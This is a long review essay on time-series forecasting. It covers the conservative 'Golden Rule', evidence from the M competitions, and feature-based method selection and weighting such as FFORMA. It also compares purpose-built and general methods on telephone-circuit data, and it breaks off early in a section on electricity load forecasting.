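J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe turned the preference for caution into a general principle in 2015, the "Golden Rule" of forecasting, which is to "be conservative". They derive 28 guidelines from it, including one to damp trends, or let them fade. If umbrella sales stand at 133 and have been rising by 4 a month, a straight-line forecast for a year ahead is 181. If the monthly increase is instead multiplied by, for example, 0.8 each time, the forecast adds 3.2, then 2.56, then 2.05 and so on, reaching about 148.

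The M competitions support this guideline. Lewandowski's method was the best in M1 at forecasting seven or more periods ahead, and Gardner attributed this to the way it usually let trends slow down. Most other methods overshot. Armstrong and Lusk proposed in 1983 that researchers test whether damping trends improves long-range forecasts in general.

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) ran a test of this kind in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, a reply to the Golden Rule. They agreed with the rule's general thrust and said that it suits the "average" situation, but they objected to applying it automatically and presented two cases in which they thought it fell short. The first used 998 of M3's longer monthly series. They compared methods on the last 36 of 126 months, forecasting from successive dates, and measured each method's error relative to that of the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment, so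 a value below 1 means that the method beat that benchmark.

| Type of series | Number | Simple smoothing | Holt (straight trend) | Damped trend | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 998 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Seasonal | 608 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Not seasonal | 390 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Stable | 249 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Unstable | 749 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

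A series counted as stable if the methods ranked in much the same order of accuracy throughout an earlier part of the data. On these series, ARIMA's error was about a third lower than simple smoothing's. Fildes and Petropoulos concluded that following a rule such as "simple is best" can make forecasts less accurate, and that forecasters can avoid this by examining their series first.

This evidence against the Golden Rule is weaker than it sounds. The damped-trend method beat ARIMA in every row, and its error was 21% lower than Holt's over all series, as the guideline on trends would predict. Fildes and Petropoulos recognised that it was hard to say which methods count as conservative. They thought the damped method breaks the rule by allowing for trend and seasons at all, but follows it in how it treats the trend. They also seem to have seasonally adjusted the data for the damped method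 but not for simple smoothing or Holt's. This would explain much of why simple smoothing did poorly on seasonal series. When it did so well in M1, the data had been seasonally adjusted.

They then checked whether ARIMA stayed ahead on the 224 series where it had been the most accurate method in the earlier stretch. On the later data its relative error was 0.939, against 0.933 for the damped trend. ARIMA was slightly better up to six months ahead and slightly worse over the full 18. So a method chosen for its past success continued to do well, but its lead over a good general method disappeared. One would expect this, because picking the series where ARIMA came first favours those where it had been lucky.

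The second case concerned explanatory variables. Armstrong, Green and Graefe advise forecasters to be cautious about the weight a statistical model gives to each variable. The extreme version of this advice is to put all the variables on the same scale and weight them equally. Fildes and Petropoulos tried this on the monthly price of unleaded petrol, using past values of the petrol price, the crude oil price, new housing starts and unemployment. They compared it with ordinary regression, which estimates a separate weight for each variable, and tested both on prices from 2005 and 2006.

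With only 24 months of data, equal weights did about as well as regression up to six months ahead and 6% worse beyond that. With 108 months, their error was 14% higher up to six months ahead and 11% higher from seven to twelve. This makes sense because estimated weights are unreliable when there are few data and improve as more arrive, so a forecaster with nine years of records loses useful information by ignoring them. But this is one price series over two years, and equal weights were more accurate two months ahead with every length of history. By the previous section's arithmetic, the result shows that the rule can fail but is little evidence of how often.

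Neither case involved a method designed for a particular industry. The performance of simple smoothing varied with the seasonality and stability of the series in the first case, and with the length of the history in the second. A forecaster could measure all three without knowing which industry the data came from.

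## The case for matching methods to data patterns instead of industries

A supermarket's monthly ice-cream sales and a hot city's electricity demand both peak every summer, while the same supermarket's toothpaste sales stay about the same all year. If a seasonal method suits the first two and simple smoothing suits the third, a forecaster should look at the shape of each series and ignore its industry. People who hold this view treat the industry label as a rough stand-in for measurable features such as trend, seasonality, noise, gaps and the length of the history.

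Choosing a forecasting method by industry can give some series the wrong method. Suppose 80% of a utility's series are seasonal, compared with 30% of a retailer's. If the utility uses a seasonal method for everything and the retailer uses simple smoothing for everything, 75% of the series get the right method, assuming equal numbers from each. A statistical test for seasonality that is right 90% of the time would do better. But if the histories are short and the test is right only 65% of the time, choosing by industry does better, and a new product has no history to test.

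### Stating the conditions

In 2001, Armstrong asked researchers to state before a competition the conditions under which their methods should do well, and why. He and his colleagues had listed 28 features that describe a series, including its recording interval, number of observations and direction of trend. These features can combine in so many ways that he thought the research might need hundreds of thousands of series and millions of forecasts.

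He also objected that M3 compared whole methods, each of which combines several procedures, such as those for handling seasonality, outliers and trend. When one method beats another, the results may not show which procedure made the difference. He proposed starting from one good model, changing one procedure at a time and testing each change on the same data.

Rob Hyndman made the same request in his 2001 commentary on M3, *It's time to move from what to why*. He repeated it in his later history of the competitions, asking organisers to study not only which methods win but when they work well.

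Armstrong proposed rule-based forecasting as the starting model, a method he and Fred Collopy had published in 1992. It used 99 rules to combine four simple forecasting methods according to 18 features of the series. People who knew the subject supplied some of these features, such as whether known forces were pushing the series up or down. Petropoulos, Makridakis and colleagues recount in *'Horses for Courses' in Demand Forecasting* (2014) how Monica Adya and others later simplified the system. A version published in 2000 had 64 rules and three methods, and needed no knowledge of the subject. In 2001 they automated the detection of features, which made the system much easier to run on large data sets without much loss of accuracy.

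### The 2014 simulation

Makridakis and Petropoulos co-wrote both the 2014 paper and the M6 paper. In the M6 paper, the "courses" in "horses for courses" are industries, but in the 2014 paper they were features of the data. The 2014 paper was an attempt to answer the question practitioners ask first, which is what method is best for their data.

Petropoulos and colleagues generated artificial monthly series by multiplying a starting level by a seasonal pattern, a trend, a cycle and random noise. They varied the last four components across six strengths each, from none to strong, and used six lengths of history, from 36 to 144 months. They generated 10,000 series for each of the 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, or 77.76 million in total. The features of these series covered the same ranges as those of M3's 1,428 monthly series.

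They forecast 18 months ahead with ten methods and five combinations. Two of the ten were commercial programs, which they ran on only 300 series per combination of features because the programs were slow. For each method, they then fitted a regression that predicts the error from the five features and the forecast horizon. The table shows some of the coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations by which a method's error changes when the feature rises by one standard deviation, so a negative coefficient means that the error falls as the feature rises.

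| Method | Average error (symmetric MAPE) | Seasonality | Trend | Cycle | Noise | Length of history | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.71 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Naive 2 | 6.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Simple smoothing | 5.81 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Holt (straight trend) | 6.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.82 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
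| Damped trend | 5.78 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Theta | 5.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Linear trend | 6.53 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Noise and cycles reduced accuracy the most, longer horizons reduced it less, and longer histories improved it slightly. The coefficient on noise is nearly the same for most methods, and the researchers concluded that practically all of them handle it equally well. Noise, the most important feature, is therefore useful for predicting how large the errors will be but of little help in choosing a method. The methods differ more in how they respond to the weaker features. For example, a straight line does badly when there are cycles, and Holt's method gains the most from a long history.

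Petropoulos and colleagues turned the coefficients into a chart for practitioners. They recommend the linear trend for series with only seasonality and trend, Holt's method for series with a trend and many observations, Theta or the naive forecast for long horizons, and the naive forecast for series with strong cycles or noise. Where several methods suit a series, they recommend averaging their forecasts.

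The advice on noise does not follow from the results. The naive forecast ignores seasonality, so its error varies mostly with seasonality, and noise accounts for a smaller share of the variation. On a series with no seasonal pattern, the naive forecast and Naive 2 are almost identical, yet Naive 2 has the highest noise coefficient in the table. The coefficients measure how sensitive a method's error is to a feature, but a forecaster needs to know how large the error will be. If noise raises one method's error from 10 to 12 and another's from 5 to 9, the first method is less sensitive to noise but still less accurate.

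When the researchers tested their approach on M3's 1,428 monthly series, they avoided this problem by using the regressions to predict each method's error directly from the features of the series. They then chose the method with the lowest predicted error. They also tried averaging up to six methods whose predicted errors were close to the lowest. A method qualified if the lowest predicted error divided by its own was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a method's predicted error could be up to about 1.4 times the lowest, and at 0.4 it could be up to 2.5 times.

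| Approach | Error, 1–4 months ahead | Error, 1–18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Single method with lowest predicted error | 12.75 | 15.90 |
| Average, threshold 0.7 | 12.35 | 14.48 |
| Average, threshold 0.4 | 11.93 | 13.80 |
| Simple smoothing for every series | 13.53 | 15.32 |
| Damped trend for every series | 12.63 | 14.59 |
| Theta for every series | 11.54 | 13.85 |

Petropoulos and colleagues report improvements of 9.9% over simple smoothing and 5.4% over the damped trend when they averaged the methods that passed their loosest threshold, which excludes few methods. That average beat Theta by only 0.4%, although Theta is a demanding benchmark here because it had already done very well on M3. Using each series' features to pick a single method for it did worse over 18 months than using simple smoothing for every series. The researchers did not report a plain average of the same methods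 on these series, so most of the gain may have come from averaging and little from the features.

One reason for the weak result may be that real series are harder to forecast than artificial ones. The methods' errors on M3 were 2.3 to 3.0 times their errors in the simulation. Real series can change abruptly, and the researchers left sudden shifts in level and trend to future work.

They ran a separate simulation of 2.16 million intermittent series, varying the average gap between sales, the variability of the amounts sold and the length of history. Longer gaps reduced accuracy the most, and the forecast horizon made almost no difference. The best method, TSB, multiplies a forecast of the probability of a sale by a forecast of its size. Its error was 2.5% lower than the next best method's. The researchers recommend TSB or a moving average for long gaps, and simple smoothing or Croston's method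 for highly variable amounts. Croston's method forecasts the size of sales and the gap between them separately, then divides the size by the gap.

### How FFORMA weights methods

The 2014 researchers assumed a linear relationship between each feature and the errors, but machine learning can find more complicated ones. The usual approach, according to the review *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025), is to run a pool of models, record which did best on each series and train a "meta-learner" to predict the best one for new series. Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2022), in *Meta-learning how to forecast time series*, did this with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On M1 and M3 data, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard benchmarks. According to *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* (2020), its performance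 in M4 was mediocre, and its designers developed it into FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which came second.

FFORMA gives every method a weight instead of picking one. Montero-Manso (2018), in *M4 methodology*, describes the procedure:

1. Hide the last part of each of the 100,000 series.
2. Forecast the hidden part with nine standard methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, a small neural network and the naive forecast, and record each method's error.
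3. Compute 42 features from the visible part of each series.
4. Train gradient-boosted trees to turn the 42 features into nine scores, one for each method, and convert the scores into weights.
5. Run the nine methods on the full series, compute the features again and average the forecasts with the weights that the trees assign.

The features include the length of the series, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how closely each value follows the one before. To measure the strength of the trend, for example, the program splits the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, then computes

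trend strength = max(0, 1 − variance of remainder / variance of seasonally adjusted series)

If the remainder has a variance of 20 and the seasonally adjusted series has a variance of 100, the trend strength is 0.8. If the trend explains none of the variance, the strength is 0.

The weight of method i depends on the scores y through a formula called the softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

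wᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Three methods that score 1, 0 and −1 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If they forecast 130, 133 and 140, the combined forecast is 131.6.

During training, the trees adjust the scores to minimise the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, not the error of the combined forecast. If the true value in the example is 131, the three errors are 1, 2 and 9, and their weighted average is about 2.0, but the combined forecast misses by 0.6 because some methods were too low and others too high. So FFORMA learns which methods are accurate for a type of series, but its training does not favour combining methods whose errors offset each other. The review *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes a later variant that replaces the features with measures of how much the methods' forecasts differ.

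FFORMA's 42 features do not include the field that M4's organisers assigned to each series. The third-placed entry, which *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* describes, grouped series of the same recording interval by whether they had a trend and a seasonal pattern, and gave each group its own set of methods. Two of the top three entries therefore matched methods to patterns without using the field, which shows that a forecaster can do very well without it. Finding out whether the field would improve forecasts would require training FFORMA with and without it and comparing the results.

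Evidence from other data is mixed. *Two-Step Meta-Learning* cites an experiment by Ali and colleagues (2018) in which a meta-learner trained on series from one domain also worked on another, as expected if patterns matter more than industries. But it also cites a 2021 meta-learner built for retail sales that forecast them better than FFORMA did. FFORMA's features may be less universal than they look. *FRANS* (2022), which presents a program that learns its own features, argues that FFORMA was created with M3 and M4 series in mind and that some of its features cannot be computed on short series.

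### What the features add to a plain average

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) reports that its method beat a simple combination of forecasts, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which combination it is compared with. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos compared methods across M1, M3 and M4 data and found that FFORMA's error was 4% to 6% lower than that of the plain average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

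A better plain combination closes most of that gap. Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020, *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*) entered M4 with the median of four forecasts, from exponential smoothing, a more flexible variant of it, ARIMA and a refined version of Theta. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two. The entry came sixth overall, second on weekly series and third on quarterly ones. Its reported advantage over its component methods implies a symmetric MAPE of about 11.9, compared with 11.7 for FFORMA's entry. FFORMA's learned system, which used 42 features and nine methods, was therefore about 1% more accurate than the median, which involved no learning.

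The ranking of the four methods changed with the recording interval. The refined Theta matched the median on yearly series, while the flexible smoothing method had more than twice the median's error on hourly ones. A forecaster who chose the wrong single method could lose far more accuracy than FFORMA gained over the median, and the median protected against this without using any features.

Petropoulos and Svetunkov also timed their combination on an ordinary laptop. It took 4.3 seconds to forecast a monthly series with 20 years of history, compared with 0.8 seconds for exponential smoothing alone. They note that large retailers need close to a million forecasts a day. The laptop would take about 50 days to forecast a million series of that length with their combination, and FFORMA's nine methods would presumably take longer.

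Features may therefore be most useful for deciding which methods to skip. In *FFORMPP*, Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) trained a model to predict each method's error from the features, so that a forecaster can run only the few methods with the lowest predicted errors. They trained it on M1, M3 and artificial series and tested it on M4, where it was about as accurate as other selection and combination methods but needed less computation. They also reviewed two decades of earlier attempts and found that few had consistently beaten simple benchmarks, perhaps because of poor features, unsuitable algorithms or too little variety in the training data.

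Recent studies have found gains of a similar size. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests 33 ways of combining forecasts against the plain median. Weighting methods by their past accuracy, without using features, cut the error by 3.7% on quantile forecasts and 1.1% on single-number forecasts. *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts* (2025) reports better results than the simple average from a system that learns when to switch from one model to another.

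Two papers from October 2026 apply the idea to other choices. *MetaARIMA* uses features to choose the settings of an ARIMA model instead of trying many settings on every series. It follows John Rice's 1976 framework for choosing among algorithms, in which a model learns to map a problem's features to the algorithm that suits it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* concerns pretrained models, which learn from series in many fields before they see the user's data. Researchers tested these models on structural features such as multiple seasonal patterns or intermittent sales, recommended a model for each feature and checked the recommendations on real data from separate collections. The improvements were modest, and the researchers concluded that a single feature or score is not enough to choose a model reliably.

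These results support the idea that data patterns affect which method is best, but the effect is small once a forecaster averages several sound methods. Choosing a single method based on a series' features has usually been disappointing. Using those features to weight several methods has done better, with accuracy gains of about 1% to 6%, depending on the combination it is compared with.

### Maps of contest data

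A rule learned from one set of series is reliable only for similar series, so forecasters need a way to check whether their data resemble a contest's. Yanfei Kang, Rob Hyndman and Kate Smith-Miles proposed one in 2017, called an instance space. They compute the features of each series, compress them into two numbers, and plot the series as a point on a flat map, where series with similar features lie close together. Colouring each point by the method that forecast it best shows where each method does well, and empty areas show the kinds of series that nobody has tested.

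The compression usually relies on principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most across the series. It then finds a second weighted sum that varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

Talagala, Li and Kang used such maps to check whether their training data covered M4. Most M4 series fell inside the area covered by M1, M3 and the artificial series, though some very long ones fell outside. M4's daily series formed a tight cluster, partly because some of them reused stretches of other series or were copies with a constant added. The 4,227 daily series therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated series would. The maps' two coordinates captured between 43% and 51% of the variation in the features, so series that are close together on a map can still differ a good deal.

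Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, examined whether contest data resemble the data that forecasters work with. The 2021 survey by Makridakis and colleagues cites their study for the conclusion that nobody could practically win a contest as large as M4 by making random choices. But a data set can be large enough to rule out luck and still leave out the kind of series that a particular company has. M4 excluded intermittent series, for example, so it has none for a retailer to learn from. The survey recommends that organisers compare the features of their series with those of other samples from the population they want to represent. To do so, they have to specify that population, and "business data" is probably too vague to be useful.

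### Information that is not in the series

If two shops had identical sales histories, their features would also be identical, so FFORMA would give them the same weights and forecasts. If one of them planned to cut its prices by 30% next week, its forecast would probably be far too low, and reweighting the nine methods could not correct it because they use only past sales.

Outside information helps most when the forecaster can know it in advance. Makridakis and colleagues, summarising evidence that Hyndman collected, report that promotions, holidays and days of the week generally improve forecasts because their future values are known. Temperature has to be forecast too, so in energy competitions it helped at short range, where weather forecasts are fairly accurate, but gave mixed results further ahead.

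This limits the position but does not refute it. A forecaster can measure how strongly a series responds to price or temperature, just as they can measure its trend, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* includes the response to outside variables among its structural features. Armstrong's descriptors also included knowledge of the forces acting on a series, but later systems dropped it because a computer could not easily extract it from the numbers. An industry label may be useful mainly because it helps the forecaster decide which outside variables to look for. For example, an engineer at an electricity company would know to collect temperatures, which the company could not learn from a list of 42 features.

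### Contests organised by condition

In 2021, Makridakis and colleagues proposed a forecasting "athlon" that would test many of these conditions directly. Its events would include forecasting with and without outside information, intermittent series, groups of related series, new products through their life cycle, and long-range forecasting with uncertain markets and competitors. The researchers argue that no single challenge can cover all these skills, and that several events would allow more varied applications and make the final ranking less random.

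The survey makes two other suggestions for the same purpose. Organisers could state their hypotheses before a contest starts, as M4's did, so that nobody can invent an explanation to fit the winners. They could also run contests on artificial series with known trends, noise and sudden changes, which would make it easier to isolate the effect of each condition. The risk is that artificial series can be much easier to forecast than real ones, as they were in the 2014 simulation.

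An athlon with different data in each event would have the same problem as the comparison between M4 and M5, because a change of winner could come from the prices, the interval or the field. A better design would use the same series in two events and supply the prices in only one. Each event could also include series from several industries. If methods ranked the same for utilities, hospitals and grocers within an event, the industry label would add no information beyond the data pattern. If the ranking still differed between industries after organisers had matched the series on their features, the features would be missing something about the industries.

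## Telephone circuits: whether a purpose-built method stays ahead

In the early 1980s the Bell operating companies, which ran local telephone service across much of the United States, needed to forecast demand for special-service circuits. These are lines outside the ordinary telephone network, such as a private line between two offices of one firm. Ionescu-Graff (1982) concluded in *A Sequential Projection Algorithm for Special-Services Demand* that the companies' four regression models did not suit these difficult demand series, and proposed instead a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates each time a new figure arrives.

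Grambsch and Stahel then built another method for the same kind of data, called robust trend, in *Forecasting demand for special telephone services* (1990). It forecast better than the state-space model in use at the time, a class of model that includes Kalman filters. Other researchers later compared robust trend with general methods on telephone data and on the mixed series of M1, which is close to the test needed to check the M6 organisers' claim.

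### Last value plus a median change

Robust trend starts from the last value and adds the same amount, called the drift, for every month ahead. Grambsch and Stahel based the drift, with some further adjustments, on the median of the past monthly changes rather than the more obvious average.

Suppose an area had 100, 98, 96, 94 and then 120 circuits in five successive months. The changes are −2, −2, −2 and +26, so the mean change is +5 and the median is −2. The next forecast is 125 with the mean and 118 with the median. Eighteen months ahead, the forecasts are 210 and 84.

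The mean change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, which here is (120 − 100)/4 = 5. It depends only on the two end values, so one odd figure at either end can make a falling trend look like a rising one. The median stays at −2 however large the jump is. Grambsch and Stahel had good reason to want an estimate that resists extreme values, because they found that stable distributions described the monthly changes well. This family includes the normal distribution, but its other members produce extreme values far more often.

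Using the median limits the effect of an outlier on the drift, but not on the starting point. A forecast of 118 is sensible if a new office park needed 26 extra circuits, but if the 120 was a typing error for 92, the next true figure will be about 90 and both forecasts are far too high. So robust trend should do best on series with steady trends and little random movement from month to month.

### The 1998 test on two collections

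The telephone collection had 263 series, each counting one type of circuit in one locality of a single US state over 71 months. About two thirds of the series fell steadily, about a quarter rose and then abruptly began to fall, and about 25 had sudden jumps or other breaks. Nearly all had outliers, but none had a seasonal pattern. Robert Fildes, a forecasting researcher at Lancaster University, reported in 1992 that robust trend was the best method on this collection.

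Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998) then compared the leading methods on both collections in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*. Robust trend again did best on the telephone data, which had 261 series after they dropped two with many zeros. On M1's 1,001 series, it did worse than simple exponential smoothing and the damped trend.

The ranking therefore changed between one industry's data and a general collection, with the same researchers running the methods. Fildes and colleagues attribute robust trend's decline on M1 to greater randomness in those series. This would matter in, for example, a series that varies around 100 with no trend and a standard deviation of 10. A forecast equal to the last value has an error with a standard deviation of 14.1, because the noise in the last value adds to the noise in the month being forecast. Simple smoothing with α at 0.3 averages out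 much of the old noise, so its error has a standard deviation of 10.8.

Robust trend had some value outside its own field. Meade (2000), in *A note on the robust trend and ARARMA methodologies used in the M3 competition*, describes it as competitive with Holt's method on the M1 data.

Most of the general lessons from M1 also held for the telephone series. Re-estimating the settings of smoothing methods at each forecast origin worked better than estimating them once, which in turn worked better than using values recommended in the literature. Fixed values chosen by studying the telephone series as a group also worked well. This form of specialisation takes less work than designing a new method, since the forecaster keeps a standard method and only takes its settings from the industry's data.

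The test favours the specialised method. Madden and Coble-Neal (2005), in *Forecasting international bandwidth capability*, describe robust trend as developed specifically to forecast these telephone series. If so, its designers had already seen these series or similar ones, so its success on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on new circuits.

Armstrong criticised the study for a different reason. In *Commentary on "Generalizing About Univariate Forecasting Methods"* (1998), he welcomed the idea of testing each study's findings on the other's data, but said Fildes and colleagues had not fully described the conditions in which a method should perform best. He wanted them to divide both collections into more types of series. Anne Koehler, a statistician, thought the error measures were of limited value.

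In their reply, published in *Commentaries on "generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"* (Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues, 1998), Fildes and his co-authors accepted that dividing the series further might be productive. They tried a division Armstrong had proposed, based on whether a series' recent trend agreed with its long-term trend, but it did not help. They still advised testing from several forecast origins, updating the settings and estimating trends in a way that outliers cannot distort.

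### Refitting the general methods

In 1998, Holt's method beat the damped trend, a result that looked wrong to many forecasters because almost every other comparison had found the opposite. Armstrong called for a replication. Everette Gardner, who had criticised M1's averages and had since co-invented the damped trend, carried one out with a colleague at the University of Houston.

Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, used the same 261 series and the same five forecast origins (months 23, 31, 38, 45 and 53), and forecast up to 18 months ahead from each. They changed how they fitted the smoothing methods, one step at a time. The table gives the average MAPE over all origins and horizons, in percent.

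| Method | As published in 1998 | Optimised settings | Plus trimmed data | Plus absolute-error fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend | 6.19 | – | – | – |
| Simple smoothing with drift | – | 7.37 | 7.10 | 6.23 |
| Damped trend | 9.72 | 7.82 | 7.24 | 6.84 |
| Holt (straight trend) | 8.05 | 8.10 | 7.92 | 7.37 |
| Theta | – | 8.47 | 7.60 | 7.57 |

The largest gain for the damped trend came from optimising its settings, which required no knowledge of telephones. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz could roughly reproduce the 1998 figure with Autocast, a program Gardner had written in 1983 that tried only a coarse grid of settings. A finer search cut the error from 9.72% to 7.82%, about two thirds of the total improvement. So poor tuning of the damped trend accounted for more than half of the purpose-built method's original lead over it. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz could not reproduce the 1998 figures for Holt's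 method at two of the five origins, and could not explain why.

Gardner and Diaz-Saiz next removed irrelevant early data. They compared the slope of the first 12 months with that of the next 11, and where a rise had turned into a fall, they discarded everything before the peak. They based this rule on plots of the series and on Fildes's earlier work, which had led them to expect falling numbers in the forecast period. An early reversal makes a trend look unreliable, so the damped method flattens its forecasts too much. If a series stands at 94 and keeps falling by 2 a month, it will reach 58 after 18 months, but a method that multiplies the monthly change by 0.9 every month forecasts 79.

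Finally, they chose the settings that minimised the average absolute error on past data, rather than the average squared error. This change brings the general methods closer to robust trend. For the changes −2, −2, −2 and +26, the single number that minimises total squared error is the mean, +5, while the number that minimises total absolute error is the median, −2. A smoothing method fitted to absolute errors therefore gains much of the protection against outliers that Grambsch and Stahel built into robust trend.

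### Exponential smoothing with drift

The general method that caught up with robust trend was simple exponential smoothing with a drift term. If S is the smoothed level, b the drift, e the latest one-month forecast error and h the number of months ahead, then

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + b + αeₜ

forecast for month t + h = Sₜ + hb

When α is 1, the level equals the latest value, so the forecast is the last value plus h times the drift, as in robust trend. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz found that the best α was 1 in about 40% of cases. In these cases the two methods differed only in how they estimated the drift.

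The method came out of work on Theta, from the M3 competition. In *Unmasking the Theta method*, Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed that Theta gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing with drift, with the drift fixed at half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. They argued that forecasters should estimate the drift instead.

Halving the slope is cautious and may suit series whose trends often fade, but it made forecasts of the telephone series less accurate. Where the count falls by 2 a month, Theta's drift is −1, so a forecast that starts at 94 falls to 76 after 18 months instead of 58. Even with the best fit, Theta's error was 7.57%, against 6.23% when the drift was estimated freely.

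The general M3 contest produced a method, Theta, that could match the purpose-built robust trend method, but only after two researchers changed the setting that had made Theta successful in M3. Without that change, Theta would have done worse than robust trend.

### Two readings of the result

The telephone data did favour a specialised method, robust trend. Its error, as published in 1998, was 36% lower than the damped trend's, and it was still about 10% lower after all the refitting. At the 18-month horizon the published errors were 11.8% for robust trend and 19.0% for the damped trend. In an area with 1,000 circuits, those errors amount to about 118 and 190 circuits. A telephone company that relied on the M1 rankings would have chosen simple smoothing or the damped trend without knowing how much accuracy it was losing.

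Fildes and Petropoulos cite the 1998 study as evidence that methods designed for a particular data set may continue to do well on it. They recommend that researchers try to develop new methods for specific circumstances.

Gardner draws nearly the opposite lesson from a wider set of studies. In *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), he reviewed 66 studies and found only seven in which smoothing methods were not reasonably accurate. One was the telephone study, and he attributed its result to the data, which had little noise and no structure except very consistent downward trends. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015), he advised running the damped trend before doing anything else.

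The 2008 result gives some support to both sides. Simple smoothing with drift had an average error of 6.23% and robust trend 6.19%. That difference is too small to matter when all the series come from one state and the same six years, so a company could have used either method. Smoothing was more accurate at the first two forecast origins and robust trend at the other three.

The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because Gardner and Diaz-Saiz tried several ways of fitting each smoothing method and could see which gave the best forecasts, while robust trend kept its 1998 score. They did not report how robust trend would have performed with the early data trimmed. Their best figures for the smoothing methods are therefore slightly too favourable, although trimming and absolute-error fitting improved accuracy at nearly every horizon.

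The general method needed knowledge of these particular series, including their outliers and early reversals. Someone had to plot the data to find this out, and the mixed series in M1 could not have shown it. The specialised collection was useful even though a specialised method turned out to be unnecessary.

Most of that knowledge concerned the shape of the series. A forecaster who did not know that the numbers were telephone circuits could have seen the steady trends and the outliers. The exception is the expectation that the counts would keep falling. The fall after an early rise might have been temporary, but Fildes's work on the industry gave Gardner and Diaz-Saiz a reason to think it would continue.

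### Other telecommunications data

If robust trend were the right method for telecommunications in general, it should also work on other data from the industry. Madden and Coble-Neal tested it on an index of internet traffic at 58 routers around the world, recorded on weekdays from February 2000 to March 2001. These series had almost no trend, a lot of randomness and occasional sharp drops. Madden and Coble-Neal used 117 days of history to forecast the next 60, repeated this from six starting dates and compared the methods with the naive forecast.

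The best method was "filtered trend", which fits a straight line to the data after removing outliers. On series without a trend, this line is close to a long-run average. Robust trend had the second-lowest average percentage error, and methods that had done well in the M competitions did relatively poorly.

| Days ahead | 1 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered trend | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
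| Robust trend | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| Holt | 1.15 | 1.95 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 4.11 | 5.01 |

The table gives each method's median error relative to the naive forecast. Robust trend was no better than the naive forecast one day ahead, and by day 60 its error was nearly twice the naive forecast's. The relative errors are more reliable here than the average percentage errors, which exceeded 90% for four of the six methods, perhaps because a few readings were close to zero.

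Second place is therefore weak evidence for robust trend. Circuit counts and router traffic come from the same industry, but circuit counts fall steadily while router traffic fluctuates around a fixed level. Like Fildes and colleagues, Madden and Coble-Neal explained their results by the properties of the data.

Robust trend seems to fail even on series much closer to the original ones. Madden and Tan (2007), in *Forecasting telecommunications data with linear models*, used the 149 telecommunications series from M3, 143 of which had falling trends. They judged these series similar to the data Fildes had used. On the 29 monthly series, Holt's method had an average error of 18.5% at 18 months, compared with 23.5% for robust trend and 23.6% for the naive forecast.

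The one-month results cast doubt on this comparison. Madden and Tan report an error of 13.6% for robust trend and 1.3% for the naive forecast. Robust trend's one-month forecast is the naive forecast plus one month's drift, so the drift would have to be around 12% of the series every month to produce this gap. But the average standard deviation of these series over their whole length was only 8% of their mean. A programming error is a more likely explanation, so the study is poor evidence against the method.

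Still, M3 included both the specialised method, robust trend, and the 149 telephone-like series. Its organisers could have compared robust trend with the general methods on those series without holding a separate telecommunications contest.

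## Energy: whether the gain lies in the method or in the inputs

Gardner and Diaz-Saiz adapted a general method to the telephone data, using only past circuit counts, and it caught up with a purpose-built one. Energy forecasters also have outside information, above all the weather, and they have had the longest run of industry contests. If such contests find special methods, the energy contests should have found some by now. Alternatively, general methods may do as well once they have the right inputs.

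### What forecasters know about electricity demand

Electricity demand, which forecasters call "load", has a curved relation to temperature because people use power for heating on cold days and air conditioning on hot ones. A year of New England data in Ziel (2018), *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, has load peaks in both winter and summer.

The curve matters whenever the temperature is uncertain. Suppose a town's load in megawatts (MW) is 1,000 + 2(T − 18)², where T is the temperature in °C, and tomorrow will be either 10° or 26° with equal probability. The load will be 1,128 MW either way. A forecaster who puts the average temperature of 18° into the formula gets 1,000 MW, which is 128 MW too low. To avoid this, load forecasters often run their model on many possible temperatures and take the quantiles of the resulting loads.

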